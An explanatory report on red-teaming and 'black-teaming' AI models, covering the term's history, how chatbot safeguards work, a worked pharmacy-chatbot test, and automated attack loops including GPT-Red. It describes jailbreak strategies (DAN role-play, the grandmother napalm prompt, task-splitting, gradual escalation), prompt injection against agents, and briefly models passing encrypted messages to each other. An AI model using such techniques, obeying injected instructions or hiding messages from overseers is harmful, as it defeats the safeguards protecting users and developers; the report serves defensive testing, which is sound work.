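# Red-teaming and black-teaming of AI models: purpose, method and who should do it

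## What red-teaming and black-teaming mean

Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people, or programs working for them, act as attackers. Red-teaming an AI model means trying, with its owner's permission, to make it behave harmfully before a real attacker does, then reporting to the owner what worked. Most of the models tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text in reply to a typed request, or prompt, and many now also run code, read files and operate other software. Harmful behaviour can therefore include giving directions for making a weapon, leaking a medical record or deleting a database.

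"Black-teaming" is a much rarer term than "red-teaming" and has no settled meaning for AI. Programmers and security firms have used "black team" for two quite different things, both of which help in thinking about tests more hostile than the usual kind. The term "red-teaming" has also moved away from its original meaning.

### From war games to computer security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of red and blue for opposing teams to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The phrase "red team" took hold in the United States during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran military simulations for the government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

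A team that plays the enemy has to think like someone who wants the plan to fail, and the American military later developed formal training in this. The official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, attributed them largely to a failure to connect information that was already known. After the attacks, the Department of Defense set up formal red-team units, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question assumptions and argue against a plan before it was carried out.

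Red-teaming in computer security kept the mock attacks but mostly dropped the arguing. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators against classified systems in the 1980s, and organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for similar work in the 1990s. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorised and organised to attack an organisation's security as a likely enemy could. Its objective is to improve the defence by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. Unlike an auditor working through a checklist, a red team chooses its moves as an enemy would. In NIST's entry for *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a blue team defends against the mock attackers over a significant period, in realistic operating conditions and under set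 rules.

Security people also distinguish red-teaming from a penetration test, in which the organisation knows that testers are coming and wants to learn whether its systems have holes. In a red-team exercise, the defenders usually get no warning and treat the intrusion as real, and the team may deceive staff or walk into the building as well as attack the network. Surprise is one of the features that AI red-teaming has mostly dropped.

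### How a chatbot's safeguards work

Attacking a chatbot rarely involves breaking into a computer system. A language model is first trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The training text includes recipes for poisons as well as soup, and nothing in this first stage makes the model treat questions about the two differently. A safeguard is anything the developer then adds to stop the model from giving harmful help.

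The most basic safeguard is refusal training. People or other models compare possible answers to a request and mark the better one, and developers then train the model to give answers like the preferred ones, which for a dangerous request means declining. A classifier is a smaller, separate AI system that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Forbes' Bosnian-language article *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a commercial example called Cygnal, from the security company Gray Swan. It monitors what goes into and comes out of a customer's model, and blocks harmful answers and attempts to use tools that the model should not use. Developers also monitor accounts, so somebody who keeps rewording a forbidden request may lose access even if no single request looked alarming.

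A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes jailbreaks as instructions in ordinary language, which users generally try on a finished model already inside a product. The user needs no access to the model's inner workings. Jailbreaks are possible partly because a trained refusal is a tendency learned from examples, not a list of forbidden subjects, so a request that looks unlike the examples may get through. *Language Model Unalignment* (2023) similarly attributes models' answers to harmful requests in languages with little training text to safety training that had hardly covered those languages. It says developers could strengthen the refusals by adding more samples.

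In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them against the interests of its user or developer. A language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text, which makes the two hard to keep apart. The danger grows as models move from answering questions to taking actions, and Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* (2026) gives this shift as the reason for a new testing service. ASAPP, which sells AI systems for dealing with customers, now checks whether poisoned documents can turn its own systems against the companies that use them. Some vendors use the term more broadly. Akamai's *GenAI Red Teaming* applies it to any crafted prompt that makes a model drop its original instructions, which would include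 many jailbreaks. The narrower sense is more useful here because it identifies the attacker and the target.

Safeguards vary a great deal from model to model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, gave an answer that broke the testers' rules 44% of the time. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%. These rates depend on one company's definition of a violation (all three researchers work at Scale AI, which does this sort of testing), so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact figures. A safeguard that blocked everything would score perfectly on these prompts but be useless. The paper also counts refusing a legitimate request as a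 failure, since most people who ask for help with security are defending something.

### What the word came to mean for AI

The red-teaming of language models dates to 2022, a year earlier than the chip maker NVIDIA puts it. That year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* had one model write half a million test questions for another. The question-writer had no special training for the task, and its questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 failures. Later in 2022 the AI company Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released 38,961 attacks for others to study. Its researchers attacked models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, but plain models and models merely prompted to be helpful, honest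 and harmless did not.

Red-teaming of AI models became widely known in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body founded by leading AI developers, described how OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals to probe its model GPT-4, with expertise ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. They worked in several rounds as the company added layers of protection. In August the White House co-hosted a public competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. According to CSET, the challenges amounted to getting a model to misbehave, for instance by confidently stating a wrong answer to a maths problem or giving away a (fake) credit card number.

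Red-teaming an AI had often come to mean typing prompts into a chatbot, and people from computer security noticed that this left gaps. CSET's analysts compared exercises like the one at DEF CON to stress-testing software rather than emulating an intruder. Such exercises leave out AI systems that don't work in language, as well as attacks on the system around the model. An attacker can copy the model and remove its restrictions, or plant a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and prompting does not test for either. Some companies did include such attacks in their own red-teaming, but CSET warned that others might not, so knowing that a model had been red-teamed did not establish that it was safe and secure.

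Formal definitions have not closed the gap, mostly because they are so broad. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, adopts the Frontier Model Forum's wording, "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, and then uses the term for any adversarial probing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) finds the idea "strikingly vague" as policy documents describe it. Its example is the US president's executive order on AI, whose definition did not settle which kinds of undesirable behaviour testers should look for. In 2025, *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* observed that the term had "taken on a life of its own" across industry and regulation, and CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* still called the AI definition "fuzzier" than the cybersecurity one.

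People disagree about whether red-teaming can be automated and what it should test. NVIDIA treats it as people exploring and trying new things, which complements automated testing, while ASAPP uses the name "Continuous Red Teaming" for software that checks for more than 50 types of vulnerability and tracks the share of attacks that succeed after each update. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) describes red-teaming as a way to evaluate a model together with its safeguards. Oathout and colleagues would go further, testing the model as attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code, and having cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous.

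Majumdar and colleagues want to revive the Fort Leavenworth half of the tradition. In their view, red-teaming should begin before anybody builds anything, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, and a company that only attacks a finished model has missed the point. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) instead treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, which would bring in realistic adversaries and formal rules of engagement, the written limits on what testers may do. The two proposals are compatible, but the second is easier to write into a contract and closer to this report's use of "red-teaming", which means authorised adversarial testing under agreed limits, with the findings going to the system's owner.

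### Two kinds of black team

IBM's Black Team dates from the 1960s, if the stories are right. The fullest account is Tim Romero's column *The Black Team* (Tangled Webs, 2002), which The Japan Times also carried. Romero writes that faulty software was costing IBM a lot of money, and managers noticed that some testers were 10 to 20 percent better than their colleagues at finding defects. They put these testers together, hoping the group would be better by about the same margin. It became twice and then dozens of times as effective, largely because its members talked shop all day, and they came to see their job as breaking software rather than testing it. They dressed in black, laughed like stage villains when they found a fault, and made more than one programmer cry. When a member left, the others chose the replacement.

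It is hard to say how much of this happened. Romero names no members or sources and calls the story "something of a legend". *Peopleware*, DeMarco and Lister's book on managing software teams, first published in 1987, opens its chapter on the team under the heading "The Stuff of Which Legends Are Made". In the best-known anecdote, the team defeats a perfect program by running a tape drive back and forth until its cabinet rocks and falls over. This anecdote comes from Solipsys' *The Black Team*, which reports it "13th hand" and does not vouch for it. The Mary Sue's *IBM's Nefarious "Black Team"* calls it likely apocryphal.

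Formal testing at IBM is better documented. Veterans writing on ibm-1401.info recall the product test of a programming tool called Autocoder, which dated from 1960, and the "alpha tests" of the System/360 computers in early 1964. It is easy to believe that this operation included a group of unusually good testers, but the only sources for the moustache-twirling and the "dozens of times" are retellings. The story is worth keeping because it describes a change of aim, from checking that a program does what it should to making it fail by any available means.

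Security firms use "black team" for people who break into buildings. NCC Group's *Black Team war stories* (2019) describes "purely an attacking team sitting under the Red Team umbrella", which talks its way past staff, leaves doctored devices lying around and bypasses barriers and door locks, sometimes with the help of surveillance or bugging equipment. The firm adds that this was a new name for an old practice.

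In NCC Group's example, consultants had to reach an application on a protected part of a client's network. They learned from an automatic email reply that the head of IT was on leave. One of them, dressed as a bicycle courier, persuaded a security guard to take him up to the secure floor with a parcel of USB sticks that carried the company's logo and the consultants' malicious software. When the head of IT returned, he gave the sticks to his administrators, the only staff without restrictions on their USB ports, and the consultants soon reached the application.

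Bulletproof, a security firm, describes how it runs its own black-team tests in *Black Teaming*. A small "control group" inside the client agrees the objectives, hours, permitted methods and authorised areas in advance, while the door staff are told nothing. The testers never work alone, and they carry written authorisation and a phone number that somebody answers day and night, in case a guard catches them. At the end, the client gets a full report on the routes in, the controls that failed and how the staff reacted.

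### Black-teaming an AI model

Black-teaming has no settled definition for AI models. An open-source tool from 2026 called *ai-blackteam* runs batches of published attacks against commercial and downloadable models, but it is presented as a "red team framework" and attacks models in the ordinary way, by sending them prompts. Researchers who use more drastic methods tend to keep the older term, red-teaming. *Language Model Unalignment* tests a model by altering its parameters, and its subtitle calls this "Parametric Red-Teaming".

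In this report, black-teaming an AI model means authorised testing that lifts one or more of the usual limits on the attacker. This definition combines the secrecy and permission of physical black teams with the willingness, in the IBM story, to use any means to break the target. The testers may attack without telling the staff who watch for misuse, or with some safeguards switched off. They may also alter the model itself, as in malicious fine-tuning, which is further training to make a model as harmful as possible so that its owner can measure the worst case.

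| | Ordinary red-team test | Black-team test | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The owner agrees in advance | The owner agrees in advance, often through a small group sworn to secrecy | None |
| Warning to defenders | Usual for AI models; network red teams often give none | May be absent: only the control group knows | None |
| State of the safeguards | Working, or as far as the developer has built them | May be weakened, switched off or trained away | As the attacker finds them; on an open-weight model the attacker can remove them |
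| Limits on method | Agreed targets, techniques and hours | Fewer limits on technique; firm limits on real-world harm | The attacker's skill, money and fear of being caught |
| Goal | Find flaws so that the owner can fix them | Learn how bad the worst case is, or whether anybody would notice | Profit, damage, information or amusement |
| What is reported | Findings, to the owner | Findings, to the owner, including what the defenders missed | Nothing; the victim has to work it out from the traces |

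Permission separates both kinds of test from a real attack. Someone with signed authorisation is still a tester even if they remove all of a model's protections. Without the developer's permission, even one mild jailbreak attempt on a public chatbot counts as an attack, whatever the motive, which is awkward for the many well-meaning outsiders who try this.

The boundary between red-teaming and black-teaming is blurry. OpenAI's outside experts probed GPT-4 while the company was still adding protections, so in some rounds they tested a less guarded model than the public received, but the exercise was considered red-teaming. An unannounced attack counts as black-teaming here because AI tests typically involve the developer's collaboration, but it would be routine for a team that tests bank networks. Naming the limit that the testers lifted is more informative than arguing over which label applies.

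Black-box testing means testing a model using only its inputs and outputs, without access to its internal workings. The name is similar to black-teaming, but the two are different. The DEF CON contestants were black-box testers, as is anyone who tries a jailbreak through a chat window. A black-team test can also be black-box, but not when researchers retrain a model to see how dangerous it could become, because they need access to its parameters.

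## How people plan and carry out a red-team exercise

OpenAI has invited outsiders to attack its models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs these campaigns. The organisers decide what they want to learn and who could help. They choose which version of the model to test, then give the testers instructions, an interface and a format for reporting their findings. Afterwards they turn the findings into repeatable automated tests. Other guides exist, including one that Japan's AI Safety Institute published in September 2024, but testers have not settled on a common method. Participants from universities, government and companies at a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that there were no best practices for red-teaming.

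Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about their medicines. The chain has licensed a language model from a developer, written standing instructions for it and connected it to customers' prescription records. The launch is a month away, and the chain worries most about dangerous dosing advice.

### Deciding what to look for

The organisers first need a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause harm, what they want and what they can do, because an instruction like "check that the chatbot is safe" is too vague to carry out. Ahmad and colleagues put it as a question to ask about each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The developer's staff usually pick the first areas, because they have seen early results and expect the new model to be more capable in particular areas. Outside experts then expand or refine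 the list. For medicine, OpenAI's sample questions include whether the model has become overconfident and whether it makes up more of its references.

The pharmacy's staff list four people to worry about. The first is a customer who has misread a label and asks an honest question. The second is a tired parent working out a child's dose from the child's weight. The third wants to know how much of a relative's medicine would do harm. The fourth is a stranger who never talks to the chatbot but plants instructions in a web page it may read, which is a prompt injection. The first two mean no harm, but testers need to play them too. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* recommends this mixture, with some testers behaving like ordinary users and others like intruders.

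The same paper recommends that threat models assume a realistic level of resources for the attacker. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot can't count on trying a million prompts, because the company may notice and close the account. The pharmacy therefore assumes an attacker with an ordinary customer login, a free evening and no technical training.

The plan also has to say what counts as a failure. The *Roadmap* argues that this should depend on the product, since an assistant for novelists can reasonably write things that a children's maths tutor should not. The pharmacy's rules allow the chatbot to repeat the dose on the official leaflet, forbid it to suggest more, and require it to send the customer to a pharmacist if the question involves a baby, a pregnancy or a possible overdose. The staff also write down how many serious failures would delay the launch. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*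 lists the threshold of acceptable risk among the questions to settle before an exercise begins. If the threshold were set afterwards, people could choose one to suit the results.

By the end of this step the pharmacy has two pages listing the four people, the rules, the threshold and the scope. The scope covers the chatbot and its link to the prescription records. For the test, the staff fill those records with made-up patients.

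### Choosing the testers and the version

The threat model largely determines who should do the testing. For GPT-4, according to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people, so it needed testers with different experience. The pharmacy recruits ten people: four pharmacists, a children's nurse, two people who look after elderly parents, a Spanish-speaking health worker and two people with a record of jailbreaking chatbots. Majumdar and colleagues point out that most testing happens in English, which the Spanish speaker helps to address.

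The organisers must also decide which version of the model the testers will attack. A model changes a great deal between its first training and its release, so testers learn different things from each version. The table is based on OpenAI's account.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Early model with no safeguards | The underlying risk, in time to influence later training | How safe the product will be; the model is also awkward to use, which can hide some of its abilities |
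| Unreleased model with some safeguards, such as refusal training | Whether the refusals hold, and what the later training has added | How safe the product will be with all its protections |
| Unreleased model with refusals and surrounding filters | How the safeguards work together | Whether account monitoring and bans would stop an attacker |
| Released product | How the full set of protections performs | Anything in time to protect the first users |

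Findings from an early version may be obsolete by the time of release. But testers who attack only the finished product can tell that an attack failed but not which safeguard stopped it. CSET suggests including an unguarded version in any test of safeguards, for comparison. The *Roadmap* recommends testing each safeguard separately as well as together, because a filter that misses the same requests as the model's own refusals may add nothing. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public version. They therefore measure only one layer of the defence and would overstate how easily a customer could jailbreak the product.

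The pharmacy can't ask for an early version, because it doesn't own the model. It does control one safeguard, a filter that blocks any reply containing a dose above the leaflet's maximum. The testers will work with the filter off and then replay every successful attack with it on.

### Instructions and records

OpenAI's instructions to testers can describe the model and its known limits, the existing safeguards, the areas that matter most and how to record results. The company often leaves testers free to explore when it wants to discover new risks, but it may specify the area, the threat model and the form of the answer when it wants to examine a known one. The interface also affects the work. An API makes it easy to run prompts in bulk, the ordinary chat window is closest to what users will see, and a purpose-built page can show several replies side by side.

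Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that the wording of the instructions can change the results. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from little more than "make the AI behave badly" to several hundred words of rules and strategy. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had the same AI attacker use them in 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models.

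Instructions that included examples of harm had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced the forbidden behaviour) of 21.7%, against 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower rate than those that did not (15.1% against 18.7%). These two comparisons are shaky, because the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which differed in other ways. But the researchers deliberately varied how precisely the instructions named the harm. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, a broad request for physical harm worked 13.9% of the time, and naming a more specific harm cut this to about 5%. Human testers may react differently from an AI attacker, but a narrow brief could make a model look safer than it is.

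The pharmacy uses two methods so that it doesn't depend on either one alone. In the first week, its testers look for any answer that would alarm them if a patient followed it. In the second, they work through a list of twenty medicines.

Each tester records every attempt, including those that don't produce a bad answer, so that the team can work out how often the model fails. Thirty bad answers in 300 conversations is a rate of 10%, while 30 in 3,000 is 1%. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a record usually contains the prompt and reply or the whole conversation, the type of problem, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level.

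In one of the pharmacy's records, a pharmacist plays a customer with arthritis who says she takes methotrexate every morning and asks whether to make up for a day she missed. The chatbot tells her to take the missed tablet as soon as she remembers. That would be fair advice for many daily medicines, but people with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The pharmacist pastes the conversation into the record, notes the date and version, files it under "wrong frequency" and marks it as high risk. On the replay, the filter doesn't block the reply because no single dose in it is above the maximum.

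### Attacks that people write by hand

The methotrexate failure appeared without any trickery, but other failures appear only when a tester tries to get round the safeguards. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). The paper draws on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and sorts what they did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Some were technical, such as writing a request in code, but most relied on ordinary language, and a few patterns account for many of them.

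In role-play, the tester gives the model a character to speak as, or claims to be someone with authority. The best-known example was DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character who supposedly had no restrictions. Someone testing a pharmacy chatbot might ask for a scene from a novel in which a gruff doctor gives advice, then check whether the doctor recommends higher doses than the chatbot normally does. Such a scene may be unlike anything in the model's refusal training.

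Testers can disguise the purpose of a forbidden request by giving a false reason for it or by hiding it in an innocent task such as a translation. Inie and colleagues' interviewees talked about distracting the model. In one notorious case, which also used role-play, users asked a chatbot to be their late grandmother, who used to tell bedtime stories about her time at the napalm factory. In the pharmacy example, a tester might claim to be a nurse checking a chart. This is hard to defend against because real nurses will ask the same question for that reason, and the chatbot can't check who is typing.

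A tester can also split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless, ask for them separately and combine the answers. Each reply may be acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that examines one message at a time has nothing to block. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra include conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention, though the conversation as a whole does. Even examining whole conversations may not be enough if the questions arrive on different days. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that breaches of some rules can't be seen in single replies, and a company may have to enforce those rules by monitoring accounts.

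In gradual escalation, the tester starts with a request the model will grant and asks for slightly more each time. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees wanted a model to explain how to turn the whole world into paper clips, a stock example of an AI taking a silly goal too far. He first asked how to own more paper clips, was told to build a factory, and then kept raising the quantity. Escalation is a multi-turn attack, one that spreads over several messages and adapts to the replies. The *Roadmap* recommends that researchers prioritize multi-turn attacks over single-message ones, partly because models trained to resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to longer conversations. A pharmacy tester might spend fifteen messages complaining that the pain is no better, to see whether the model's advice gradually goes beyond what the leaflet allows.

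Testers often combine these patterns, and a grid helps them keep track. One interviewee who tested models for bias described a spreadsheet with groups of people along one side and types of attack along the other. The pharmacy can do the same with its twenty medicines and four patterns, which gives 80 squares. Any empty square is a combination nobody has tried.

Individual prompts go out of date quickly because developers patch models against them. Inie and colleagues found that techniques, such as a particular wording, went out of date faster than the strategies behind them. OpenAI was still testing for prompt injection in September 2026, although one interviewee had wondered whether it was already obsolete by late 2022. OpenAI reported that month that its models' resistance to instructions hidden in outside material had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%.

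### Judging, fixing and retesting

After the testing, the organisers must decide which records matter. OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they must write one or change what they want the model to do. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, then built safeguards and a test to detect any other voice.

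Suppose the pharmacy's testers log 600 conversations and flag 45 of them. Two pharmacists who took no part in the attacks mark each one without seeing the other's marks, and a third settles their disagreements. Thirty replies break the written rules and nine are harmless. In the other six, the chatbot gave correct advice about a medicine that a doctor had prescribed for somebody else. No rule covers that, so the chain writes one. When the testers replay the 30 rule-breaking attacks with the filter on, it blocks 18 of the replies, and the other 12 still reach the customer.

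The chain can't retrain the model, so it extends the filter to cover how often a patient takes a medicine as well as how much, and it rewrites the standing instructions. The testers then repeat the 12 attacks, and 11 of them fail. They also try new wordings, since a fix may block only a particular sentence. Finally, they ask the chatbot 200 ordinary questions and find that it now refuses to tell nine customers the dose printed on their own box, so the chain has to loosen the filter and test again. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend this last check, saying that organisations should track, rank and fix each finding, then verify that the fix has caused no new problem.

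Attacks from a red-team exercise are worth keeping because developers can reuse them in later tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used testers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the bad ones. It tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds as well as new ones. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it would reproduce each reported jailbreak, apply a fix and test again, and would continue automated attacks after release.

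These tests cannot show that the chatbot is safe because, as CSET points out, a test can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. CSET calls the result a snapshot of what may happen under particular conditions. If the developer updates the pharmacy's model in the spring, the winter results describe the old version. The work is also expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues expect it to demand more expertise as models improve, because the person judging an answer must know enough to recognise that it is dangerous.

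### From pastime to job

Formal red teams for language models barely existed when Inie and colleagues did their interviews, so the researchers looked for people who were posting jailbreaks online. They found employees of Microsoft and Google, as well as an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. Most kept no orderly records, though many thought they should.

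The researchers used these conversations to define red-teaming a language model as non-malicious, manual work that seeks out the model's limits, depends on a team effort and requires "an alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work. The term "non-malicious" needs some care because the study looked only at people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and the researchers accept that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. Many of these hobbyists also had no permission from the developers, so their attempts were not red-teaming in the sense that requires authorisation.

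Much red-teaming is now automated, including 190 of the 228 exercises and methods in Feffer and colleagues' review. People still attack models by hand, increasingly as a job. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or worked closely with those who did, in companies, universities and government projects. One described a normal day as reading about new threats, agreeing a test plan with colleagues, setting up the test, attacking, and writing a report with suggested fixes. In many of these workplaces, the same people attacked the system and advised on its defence. Eleven interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

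Even an organised exercise can go wrong. Companies often tested a product just before its release, when little could change. When the researchers asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they got vague answers, and few testers had drawn on research about users. On one team, each member monitored a list of keywords and discussed nothing else. A contractor recalled that managers liked the fake weather disasters his team got a system to produce, and thought they might be good for publicity, but later ordered the team to stop attacking. "They want the blue team to win," he said. Seventeen interviews in one country can't show how common this is, but the pressure he described could arise wherever the people who order a test also want to launch the product.

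### What the critics object to, and a reply

The best-known critique is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and colleagues. It examines six exercises, run on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the models at the DEF CON event. The goals were often vague, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and some testers short of time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce. Only half of the exercises led to published examples, and none came with a full account of its cost. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The paper concludes that using red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

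The fact that no release was stopped is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer that finds a flaw, fixes it and then releases the model has used the test properly. But outsiders often couldn't tell whether the flaws had been fixed, because developers published so little about the fixes. The six cases also come from public reports, and according to the paper, companies may do better work in private.

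Companies do have reasons for keeping quiet about their tests. A published jailbreak helps attackers, and test details can be commercially sensitive, as participants at CSET's workshop recognised even though they wanted more openness. In a later paper, Feffer and colleagues propose that developers publish the instructions they gave testers or, if that is too risky, describe their main features, because a success rate means little to anyone who doesn't know what the testers were told to do. The pharmacy could safely publish its threat model, its testers' backgrounds, the version they attacked and the areas they did not test.

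Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the data, software, staff and users around it. They propose adding a wider kind of red-teaming that covers seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. They admit that this takes a lot of coordination, and that methods from computer security may not work for systems as unpredictable as AI. CSET adds that testers' time is limited, which is one reason exercises stay narrow.

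Suppose the pharmacy's prescription records store children's weights in pounds, but the chatbot treats the figures as kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) would get a dose meant for someone more than twice as heavy. A test of the model alone would miss this error because the model's arithmetic is correct.

The main reply to the critics is that loosely directed people find things that more systematic methods miss. The best evidence comes from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* itself, where, in all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that such methods seemed to have missed. A person can follow up an odd answer instead of being limited to questions that somebody has already thought of, as a fixed test is. OpenAI's testers got round DALL-E's ban on sexual images by asking for innocent things that looked like forbidden ones. They also discovered that GPT-4 could encode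 and decode text, which led the company to study whether models could pass each other encrypted messages.

This supports open-ended searching, but testers can and should still record what they searched for. At the pharmacy, the person most likely to catch the mix-up between pounds and kilograms is the children's nurse, who asks about a made-up four-year-old during the unscripted first week and thinks the answer looks high. By the second week, the testers can add that question to the fixed test.

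## How AI systems search for attacks

The pharmacy's ten testers held 600 conversations in two weeks. A program can hold that many in minutes, and language models have been writing test questions for one another since 2022. But asking more questions is a crude way to search on its own, because the ten-thousandth may be no better aimed than the first. Newer systems use each reply to choose the next attempt, as did the man who kept raising his paper-clip order.

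### The loop

An *attacker* model proposes an input, and the *target*, the model under test, replies. A *judge* scores the reply, and the attacker uses the score to revise its input and try again. The judge may be another language model, a classifier or a few lines of code that look for a forbidden word.

Suppose the pharmacy gives an attacker the goal of getting the chatbot to give a dose above the leaflet's maximum. The attacker first asks directly, the chatbot refers it to a pharmacist, and the judge scores the attempt one out of ten. The attacker then invents a patient, the chatbot makes a vague remark about stronger doses, and the judge scores that attempt four. The attacker keeps the patient, changes the rest of the prompt and tries again, repeating this until the chatbot gives a forbidden dose or the budget runs out.

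*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as the common structure of many successful attacks, including manual ones. The automated versions differ mainly in how they revise. Gradient methods use the target's parameters to calculate which small change in wording would make the forbidden answer more likely. Search methods keep a pool of promising attempts and have a language model improve on them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's parameters after each success, so later attacks build on earlier ones.

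In the team's own search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidate attacks at each step, and a second model scored them from 1 to 10. A pass or fail result would not separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so the search would become random guessing.

The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran such attacks against 12 published defences. Attackers' success rates against most of the defences had originally been reported as near zero, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence was a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in text it reads. A standard fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. A good score against a fixed set of attacks may therefore show only that the defence can stop those particular attacks.

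An attacker also makes better use of each attempt when it sees the replies. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that the same attacker, given the same number of attempts, succeeded more often when it could build on earlier attempts than when it started afresh each time. The gap widened as the number of attempts grew.

### Where the loop fails

The attacker tries to raise the judge's score, which is only an approximate measure of harm. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues rewarded an attacker for making a certain phrase more likely to appear in the target's answer. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times. Because language models tend to continue repetitions, this earned high scores that had little to do with the defence. Wallace and colleagues describe a target told never to use emoji or other symbols. Their attacker asked it to answer in Chinese,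 and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

Such errors can outnumber the real attacks. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one automated search reported 26 findings, of which five were real attacks. Somebody has to read the reported successes, as Nasr's team did for all of theirs, but this catches only false alarms, because nobody rereads the dangerous answers that the judge passed as harmless. A judge that checked the pharmacy's chatbot for doses above the maximum would have approved the daily methotrexate, as the filter did, however many times the loop ran.

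The attacker can also get stuck on one type of attack, because training rewards whatever works and gives little incentive to find another method once one succeeds. All five real attacks in the case study were of the same type. Three shorter searches together found only three real attacks, but of two types.

Gradient methods often produce near-gibberish that no real person would write. This may not matter if the pharmacy fears a determined attacker, who can paste it in, but testers learn little from it about how the model will respond to a tired parent. An attack can also be unrealistic because it requires access that an outsider lacks. For example, an outsider might be able to edit a web page that the target's search tool finds, but not change how the tool works.

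Finally, the search may run against the bare model, or a small stand-in for it, instead of the product people use. The three designs below address these weaknesses in different ways.

### GPT-Red: an attacker that trains against its defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing, and has kept it for internal use.

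In each round, a defending model gets an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, perhaps the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original text at that spot. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the attack, then submits a final version.

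GPT-Red gets no reward if automated checks find that its attack breaks the limits, for instance by being too long or in the wrong format. If the attack passes, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the task. Without the requirement to finish, the defender could win by doing nothing. Training then adjusts both models.

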